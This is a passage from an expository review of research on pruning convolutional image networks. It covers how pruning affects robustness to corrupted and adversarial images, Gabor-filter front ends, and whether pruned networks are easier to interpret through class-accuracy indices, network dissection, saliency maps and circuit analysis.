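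They also report a relative accuracy loss of 60% on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because networks get them wrong. The loss is small in absolute terms, from 0.9% to 0.4%.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) defined a network's prune potential on a given test as the largest share of its weights that can be removed without raising the error by more than 0.5 percentage points. They removed either single weights or whole filters, and compared the prune potential on ordinary images with its average over many corruptions.

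| Network | Single weights: ordinary | Single weights: corrupted | Whole filters: ordinary | Whole filters: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 67% | 65% | 55% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 81% | 85% | 66% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 76% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 86% | 64% | 14% | 14% |

In most cases, a network pruned as far as its accuracy on ordinary images allowed had been pruned too far for corrupted images. Averaging over corruptions hides large differences between them. Without losing accuracy, ResNet-20 could be pruned about as much on JPEG-compressed images as on ordinary ones, but almost not at all on images with several kinds of noise.

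A low prune potential doesn't imply a large loss of accuracy, because the measure allows a drop of only half a point. Corrupted images lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by up to about 2 points more after pruning single weights than before pruning, and by up to about 3 points more after pruning filters.

The filter-pruning results in this table are the most relevant to early filters. However, they don't isolate the effect of pruning the first layer, because the method removed the same share of filters from every layer, choosing them by L1 norm.

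Liebenwein and colleagues also found that, on noisy images, a pruned network's predictions matched the original network's more often than a separately trained network's did. Pruning therefore changes a network less than retraining it from scratch does, even when pruning makes the network more fragile.

### When pruning makes a network more robust

The opposite result comes from Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*. They pruned single weights from five VGG-style and ResNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, removing between 50% and 95%, and repeated each experiment five times. They compared three families of method:

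| Method | What happens to the weights | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or gradual pruning | Pruned after or during ordinary training | Fell, especially with heavy pruning |
| Rewinding | After each round of pruning, the network trains again in full, either from its early weights or with only the learning-rate schedule restarted | Rose moderately |
| Pruning at initialisation | The weights stay at their random values, and training only chooses which ones to keep | Rose most |

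Ordinary accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly with rewinding, and sometimes fell slightly with pruning at initialisation.

They then added striped patterns of a single spatial frequency to the test images. With 80% of the weights removed, pruning at initialisation lowered the error by up to 50 percentage points at some frequencies. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by up to 10 points at others. The benefit therefore extends beyond the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

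Differences in pruning method explain part of the conflict between these studies. Hooker and colleagues used gradual pruning, which also reduced robustness in the experiments of Diffenderfer and colleagues. But method doesn't explain the results of Liebenwein and colleagues. They repeated the whole learning-rate schedule after each round of pruning, the same procedure as one of the two rewinding methods that improved robustness in Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments.

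Some of the remaining difference may come from the measure used. Suppose a network can lose 85% of its weights under 12 corruptions but none under three kinds of noise. Its average prune potential is 68%, a clear drop from 85%. Average accuracy on corrupted images may still go up if pruning slightly raises accuracy under the 12 corruptions.

Spare capacity may also matter. In the table from *Lost in Pruning*, the wide ResNet's potential for weight pruning fell by only 2 points. Diffenderfer and colleagues likewise found that pruning most of the weights at initialisation helped larger networks more.

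*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) makes both explanations less certain. They pruned two ResNets and two transformers using learning-rate rewinding on ImageNet, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round, and tested them on 17 sets of distorted or stylised images. Accuracy mostly fell as pruning increased, and at high pruning levels the larger networks lost more than the smaller ones.

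There were exceptions with ResNet-18, which improved on silhouettes after several amounts of pruning. On two sets of images that test colour, it did best after the third and fourth rounds, with about 49% and 59% of the weights removed. These gains were isolated, so they don't establish that pruning makes a network rely more on shape. The gains from rewinding on CIFAR-10 evidently don't extend to all networks and tests.

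The training images have a more dependable influence. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine corruptions in training and retraining, pruned networks regained much of their prune potential on corruptions they hadn't seen. Some corruptions still allowed much less pruning than ordinary images did. The unseen corruptions also came from the same four families as those used in training (noise, blur, weather and digital changes), so the experiment doesn't show that such training protects against a completely new kind of damage.

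Evidence is mixed on whether pruning makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Liebenwein and colleagues cite two studies in which pruned networks were at least as robust as before and three in which they were less robust.

### First-layer filters in networks trained to resist attacks

None of these experiments pruned the first layer alone. In ResNet-50, the first layer holds 9,408 of about 25 million weights, so removing 90% of the network's weights could leave that layer almost untouched. Nobody seems to have removed AlexNet's colour filters and tested the pruned network on ImageNet-C.

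Networks that are already robust provide a different kind of evidence. In adversarial training, each step finds a perturbation that fools the network, then trains the network on the perturbed image. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the 3 × 3 filters of 71 public networks trained this way with those of ordinary networks of the same designs.

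Gavrikov and Keuper found that the filters differed most in the deepest layers and in the first layer. The first-layer difference disappeared when they added the second layer's filters to the comparison. The first-layer result covers only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because they excluded the ImageNet networks' first-layer filters, which were larger.

Ordinary first layers contained a variety of patterns, but almost all the robust ones had many filters that just take a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, much as a 1 × 1 filter would. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the ReLU then turns these filters into thresholds that block small perturbations.

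A filter with a large negative bias can remove a small adversarial perturbation from dark areas of an image while passing it on in light ones. For example, suppose a filter adds the three colour values of one pixel and a bias of −300, then applies a ReLU. A dark grey pixel (60, 60, 60) gives 180 − 300 = −120, which the ReLU sets to zero. An attack that changes each value by up to 8 can move the sum by at most 24, so the output is still zero. A light pixel (200, 200, 200) gives 300, which the same attack can change to anything from 276 to 324.

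Activation maps from one network are consistent with this: the perturbation vanished from some regions of each map, such as the cat or the background. But Gavrikov and Keuper didn't test whether removing the filters reduced robustness, so they haven't shown how much the filters contribute.

A filter of this kind responds to the hue of a uniformly coloured patch if its three weights are unequal, so some may count as colour filters. The pruning order found in an ordinary AlexNet might then not predict the order in a robust network well.

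Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 86.9%, compared with 92.2% for their counterparts trained without it. For ImageNet, the averages were 60.7% and 78.5%. Under attack, the robust networks averaged 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 30.8% on ImageNet.

Restricting the early filters to Gabor patterns can also improve robustness. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes networks whose early layers learn only the settings of Gabor filters, such as width and angle. Combined with a penalty on how much a layer can amplify small changes, this restriction improved robustness to attacks by almost 18% on certain networks.

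### Fixed Gabor filters at the front

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first block of ResNet-50 with fixed Gabor filters that are not trained at all. They set the filters' angles, sizes and spatial frequencies from measurements of cells in the visual cortex of primates. Half of the 512 resulting maps behave like simple edge detectors, and the other half tolerate shifts in position, like complex Gabor units. The block then adds random noise to every output to mimic the noisy responses of real cells.

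The table compares top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The last row follows from the changes they report when they trained the network without noise.

| Network | Ordinary | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Fixed Gabor filters with noise | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Fixed Gabor filters without noise | 74.3% | 41.5% | 20.5% |

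The Gabor filters alone raised accuracy by about 3 points on corrupted images and 4 points under attack. Nearly all the remaining protection against attacks required the noise, but adding the noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the combined improvement over attacks and corruptions.

These attacks were weak. Those that limited the change to each pixel value separately allowed at most one step on the 8-bit scale, compared with eight in the CIFAR-10 tests above. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10 the Gabor filters without noise gave no robustness to attacks.

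Each filter in the front end receives only the red, green or blue values, so none of them can compare colours. Even so, the version without noise lost only 1.3 points on ordinary photographs. Later layers can still compare colours by subtracting one colour's map from another's. The small loss shows that ImageNet accuracy hardly depends on making the comparison in the first layer, provided the rest of the network trains with this front end from the start.

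Dapello and colleagues also trained a version without the filters for fine detail. Compared with the full front end, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on corrupted images but fell by 4.7 on ordinary ones and by 3.8 under attack. Leaving out early filters can therefore improve one kind of robustness while reducing another. Because they trained each version from scratch, the result doesn't predict the effect of pruning these filters from a finished network.

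The mix of filters may matter as much as their shape. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested two noise-free Gabor front ends on corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet. With the mix of filters found in primates, accuracy was 7.9% higher (relative) than for an ordinary ResNet-18. Sampling the filter settings evenly from the same ranges lowered that accuracy by 8.7%, which cancelled the gain. In the evenly sampled network, filters for very fine detail had much more influence on the next layer.

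The word "necessary" in their title may be too strong. When Dapello and colleagues made the same change to their ResNet-50, accuracy on corrupted images fell by only 1.1 points.

The results are more favourable for shifts in style. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, report that fixed Gabor filters improved accuracy by around 20% to 30% on new kinds of test image. Freeman (2026), in *Making neural networks more neural*, describes a recent network by Kang and colleagues with a hard-wired first layer. After training on photographs, it also performed well on sketches, unlike conventional networks.

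Adding Gabor filters seems to help most when the rest of the network is weak. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, photographed ten objects from four distances, trained networks on one distance and tested them on the other three. They placed Gabor filters at four angles before each network's own first layer. With two stripe widths, AlexNet's average accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.6%. They saw no significant overall difference for ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, and a single set of filters lowered ResNet-18's average from 92.1% to 88.2%. All the images were greyscale, so the experiment tests edge filters only when the network has no colour information to use.

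## Is a pruned network easier to interpret?

Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned AlexNet mainly so that people would have fewer filters to inspect. They write that pruned networks keep the same variety of patterns "with an order of magnitude fewer filters". If so, someone who looks only at the remaining filters should miss little.

Their results show a much smaller reduction. At 54% accuracy with fine-tuning, AlexNet's first layer still had 58 of its 96 filters, and no layer had lost half. Pruning all five layers together, instead of one at a time, would presumably reduce accuracy more. The tenfold figure is closer to their savings in storage, but much of that saving came from storing the weights more compactly, which doesn't change the number of filters.

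A network could be easier to interpret because it has fewer parts, because each part has a clearer meaning, or because each decision involves fewer parts. Filter pruning guarantees only fewer parts. Abbasi-Asl and Yu froze AlexNet's surviving first-layer filters during fine-tuning, so those filters were no clearer than before. Decisions may even become harder to trace if each remaining filter has to do several jobs.

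### Naming a filter by the classes that need it

Abbasi-Asl and Yu also wanted to describe filters in words. Their class-specific CAR index measures how much accuracy one class loses without a given filter:

CARᶜ(i) = accuracy on class c with the full network − accuracy on class c without filter i.

If the network recognises 20 of 25 pictures of oboes, but only 15 without filter i, the index for oboes is 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points. The classes with the highest index values describe the filter.

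They give three examples from AlexNet's fifth layer. One filter mattered most for classes with smooth curves, such as steel arch bridges and soup bowls, and least for classes such as mailbags and altars. Another mattered most for classes with patterns like the head of an insect or a bird. The third mattered most for long tools, especially musical instruments such as the oboe and the banjo. In each case, the image patches that activated the filter most showed similar shapes. But all three were among the most important filters in the layer, so they may be unusually easy to describe.

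The index suits early layers less well, as Abbasi-Asl and Yu acknowledge. A first-layer filter for vertical edges helps the network recognize bridges, mailbags and oboes, and a list of classes can't describe what it detects. A convincing list can also arise by chance. In the earlier example of a filter whose removal makes 300 right answers wrong and 250 wrong answers right, about 30 of the 1,000 classes would end up with at least two fewer right answers on their 25 images even if the changes were spread at random.

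Duplicate filters cause a different problem, because the index doesn't describe either copy until pruning removes the other. This is a good reason to prune a network before trying to name its filters, but Abbasi-Asl and Yu don't compare the descriptions before and after pruning.

### Compressed models of brain responses

Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues, including Abbasi-Asl, used CAR pruning in neuroscience in *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025). They predicted the brain scans of six people who had watched hours of film clips. AlexNet turned each frame into activations, and a weighted sum of these predicted the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue.

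They then removed the filters with the lowest CAR indices from each layer until prediction accuracy on a validation set fell by about 2%. This removed 44% of the filters in the first layer, 50% in the fourth and 17% in the fifth. On new clips, the pruned models predicted the responses of most brain areas about as well as the full models did. Removing the same number of filters at random lowered accuracy by 6% to 8% in the early visual areas, V1 to V4.

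Kamali and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which clip a person had been watching, and filter pruning made little difference. The pruned models were correct 90.6% of the time on one set of scans and 83.3% on the other, compared with 91% and 81.6% for the full models.

To find out what a voxel responds to, Kamali and colleagues ran 10,000 photographs through its model and picked the ten with the highest predicted responses. The more these ten have in common, the easier it is to describe the voxel. The team measured this similarity, which they call stability, as the average correlation between the ten photographs' AlexNet activations. Pruning raised stability by 0.04 to 0.07 in eight of nine brain areas and hardly changed it in the ninth.

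A model with fewer filters has fewer ways to produce a strong response, so any pruning might make the top photographs more alike. But in V1 to V4, stability was 4% to 8% lower with random pruning, so the choice of filters mattered in those areas. In the other five areas, random pruning did just as well. Kamali and colleagues explain that AlexNet's fully connected layers predict those five areas best, and that filter pruning doesn't affect these layers. If so, it is unclear why stability also rose in those areas.

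A more stable description isn't necessarily more accurate. For V1, the full and pruned models had only 55% of their top 50 photographs in common, although both predicted the scans about equally well. Conclusions about a voxel therefore depend partly on which model one examines.

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, achieved a much greater reduction. They compressed a 60-million-parameter model of neurons in macaque area V4 into models with about 12,000 parameters each, 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy. These models were small enough to examine in detail. They had similar early filters but combined them in different ways. For a neuron that responds to dots, Cowley and colleagues worked out how the combination in its model produces this response, which gives experimenters a hypothesis to test in real neurons.

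This is the best evidence that compression can help people understand a model. But predicting a neuron's response is a much narrower task than distinguishing 1,000 classes, so the result doesn't show how far one could compress AlexNet. Small models can also be built without pruning. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate small network, with only two convolutional layers, to each neuron in mouse V1. These networks predicted over 70% of the variance in the neurons' responses, and the team used them to study how a neuron comes to respond to a pattern despite changes in the image.

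### Do the remaining units have clearer meanings?

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning changes how many units respond to something people can name. Pruning might make a network easier to interpret if superfluous weights obscure a simpler function, or harder if the smaller network has to pack several concepts into each unit.

They pruned ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round and then retraining almost from the start. To find each unit's meaning, they used network dissection, which marks the positions where a unit is most active and compares them with regions people have labelled as a colour, texture, object or scene. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that either region covers, and a unit counts as interpretable if it scores above 0.05 for some label. This is a low bar,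 since a unit that is most active at 200 positions, 60 of which are among 1,000 positions labelled "dog", scores 60/1,140 = 0.053 and counts as interpretable.

The number of interpretable units in the last group of convolutional layers stayed about the same until pruning had removed 83% of the weights. With further pruning, it declined along with accuracy.

Individual units changed more than you would expect from the total. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. Only about 56% (0.8 × 0.7) therefore still responded to their original concept, so anyone who had labelled the units before pruning would have to check them all again.

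Frankle and Bau removed individual weights and warn that removing filters might have a different effect. von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, tried both on InceptionV1, and also removed some of the connections between filters. They measured interpretability with an automatic score that estimates how well an observer, after seeing images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, could judge which new images activate it strongly. The correlation between this score and the share of the network removed was only 0.092. This rules out a steady trend, but interpretability could still rise with light pruning and fall with heavy pruning.

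Networks whose accuracy had fallen to 0.1%, no better than guessing, could also get high scores. Von Rad and Seuffert suggest this could happen if a network mainly distinguishes colours, because it is then easy to predict which images will activate its units. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes something similar in a ResNet-18. After pruning, the researchers reset the surviving weights to their random starting values, and some units responded to simple concepts such as colours before any retraining.

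These measures give high scores to units that are easy to name, whether or not the network depends on them. Many first-layer colour filters would probably score well, so pruning by the CAR index may first remove some of the filters that are easiest to interpret.

### Saliency maps and concepts

A saliency map shows how much each pixel influenced a network's decision. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) studied how pruning affects these maps in a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed between 10% and 70% of its weights. Accuracy was 84.2% before pruning and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed.

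The maps came from two methods, vanilla gradients and integrated gradients. Vanilla gradients measure how quickly the score for a class changes as each pixel changes. Integrated gradients add up these gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph. With both methods, light pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, and the improvement levelled off after 10% to 20% of the weights were removed.

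To test whether the maps identified the right pixels, Suwal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A steeper fall suggests that these pixels mattered. Vanilla gradients did best at 20% pruning, and integrated gradients at 50% to 70%.

Heavy pruning looked much worse when the researchers examined the network's concepts, the patterns that recur in its activations for a class. For parachutes, the unpruned network's main concepts were brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. From 30% pruning onwards, the canopies became mixed with water scenes and unrelated textures, and at 70% most of the concepts were mixed or irrelevant. The saliency maps from integrated gradients therefore scored best on one measure at the pruning level where the concepts were worst. However, the researchers judged the concepts by eye and for only one class.

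Cassano and colleagues measured how much of a saliency map falls inside the outline of the object:

share inside the object = relevance of pixels inside the outline / relevance of all pixels.

They also counted how many of the highest-ranked pixels were inside. ResNet-18 improved in both accuracy and these scores with about 15% of its weights removed, and ResNet-50 did so with about 26% removed. One of the two transformers improved partly at 50%, and the other had no such point. With heavier pruning, the ResNets' scores stayed steady or rose while accuracy fell, whereas the transformers' scores mostly fell along with accuracy.

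Another test located objects without labels by grouping patches with similar network activations. ResNet-18 did best with 85% of its weights removed. The simpler of the two transformers did well at 40%, 60% and 90%, but failed beyond 95%. Evidently, no single amount of pruning makes every network easier to interpret by every measure.

A map can also cover the right object when the network recognises it for the wrong reason. Cassano and colleagues show a photograph of a fish that ResNet-50 classified as a chameleon and then, after more pruning, as a Komodo dragon. The maps increasingly emphasised the fish's scales and a net. The scales are inside the fish's outline, so relevance assigned to them raises the score even though it led to the wrong answer.

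In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023), the full network recognised malignant skin lesions by signs such as a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks. When pruned to 23% of its weights, it also used a typical pigment network, which is clinically irrelevant to malignancy. A doctor could understand both explanations, but the pruned network's explanation was less clinically sound.

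### Separating pruning from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a network even without pruning. Von Rad and Seuffert found that a network with 60% of its parameters removed reached 72.3% accuracy after fine-tuning, about 2 points more than the original. But an unpruned copy reached 72.1% after 50 extra passes through the training images, so the extra training explains nearly all of the improvement. They don't report the same comparison for interpretability.

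Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, made this comparison for DeiT-III, a vision transformer. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and fine-tuned it, then fine-tuned an unpruned copy in the same way as a control.

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned only | 70% pruned and fine-tuned | 90% pruned and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
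| How well single neurons identify a class (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Advantage of saliency maps over a random order of pixels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered the score for how informative single neurons are from 0.853 to 0.773. The network with 70% of its weights pruned scored 0.791, slightly better than this control, so its drop from 0.853 isn't evidence that pruning made single neurons less informative. In a second transformer, however, pruning lowered the score.

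The last row of the table comes from a deletion test like that of Suwal and colleagues. The pruned networks lost confidence faster both when Zhang deleted the pixels that the saliency maps ranked highest and when Zhang deleted pixels at random. The first result would normally mean better maps, but the result with random pixels shows that the pruned networks were simply more fragile. The same may be true of the ResNet-18 in Suwal and colleagues' experiment.

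Pruning clearly made the weights more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups with few strong connections between them. Zhang tested whether each decision involved fewer parts as a result by looking for class circuits, small sets of nodes (neurons and other internal values) that are enough to reproduce the model's decision about one class. The method replaces the activations of all other nodes with their averages.

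Pruning made the circuits slightly larger. In the original model, a circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes on average, or about 11,100. Among circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well, fine-tuning alone increased this share by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning 70% of the weights increased it by another 0.58. The pruned circuits had about a third as many weights, but that is roughly what one would expect in any part of a network that has lost 70% of its weights.

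The circuits do contain the weights a class depends on. Pruning 70% of the network's weights without fine-tuning lowered accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring only the weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the circuit's weights recovered 93% of the lost accuracy, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%.

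Zhang removed individual weights from transformers, so the result may not apply to filter pruning in AlexNet. Training a network to be sparse from the start may also make it easier to interpret than pruning it afterwards. Zhang cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found circuits with about 16 times fewer connections in language models trained with most weights fixed at zero. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organised.

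### Pruning to isolate one feature

Whether pruning is useful depends partly on what one wants to explain. A neuroscientist can use any accurate model of the brain, so a smaller one is usually preferable. But someone who has to explain a network already in use needs to know how that network works, and a pruned and retrained copy may reach its answers differently.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, avoid this problem by pruning temporarily. They choose one filter and look for the smallest part of the network that still produces nearly the same activations in it. If f(x) is the filter's response to image x and f̄(x) is its response after pruning, they try to

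minimise Σ |f(x) − f̄(x)|, keeping at most κ connections.

Each connection is the slice of weights that one filter applies to one input map. The method does no fine-tuning, so everything that remains was in the original network. It scores each connection much as the Taylor approximation described earlier does, but with the chosen filter's response in place of the loss. A connection can therefore get a high score even if it hardly affects the network's accuracy.

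One filter in AlexNet's third layer depended on 12,864 connections. Hamblin and colleagues reduced these to 13, few enough to draw in a single diagram, and the filter's responses to 2,000 photographs remained highly correlated with the originals. The diagram showed that the filter mainly detected a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its patch, although a generated image had suggested that it detected something complicated.

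Pruning for accuracy can remove a filter that pruning to isolate a particular detector would keep. For example, the CAR index may rank a first-layer colour filter as expendable because average accuracy hardly depends on it, even if a magenta-dot detector can't work without it.

The method can also separate a unit's responses to different objects. A fifth-layer filter responded to terriers' faces and metal cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues found one set of connections that preserved its response to terriers and another that did so for cylinders. The two sets shared their first-layer connections but differed in later layers. When the researchers divided the same pictures into two random halves, each with terriers and cylinders, the resulting sets were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the filter combines two separate computations rather than responding to some hidden similarity between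 the pictures.

One fourth-layer filter responds to circles. It detects arcs at different angles through sets of connections that overlap by less than 10%, but it uses the same connections for arcs of different sizes. It responds negatively to right-angled corners, which helps it distinguish circles from squares.

Some features can't be reduced to a simple diagram. In AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, some filters kept nearly the same responses with only 0.1% of their connections, but others changed quickly as pruning continued. The correlation Hamblin and colleagues used also ignores scale, so a circuit whose responses are all half as strong as the original's would get a perfect score. Each diagram explains only one filter, so explaining a whole decision would mean combining many diagrams.
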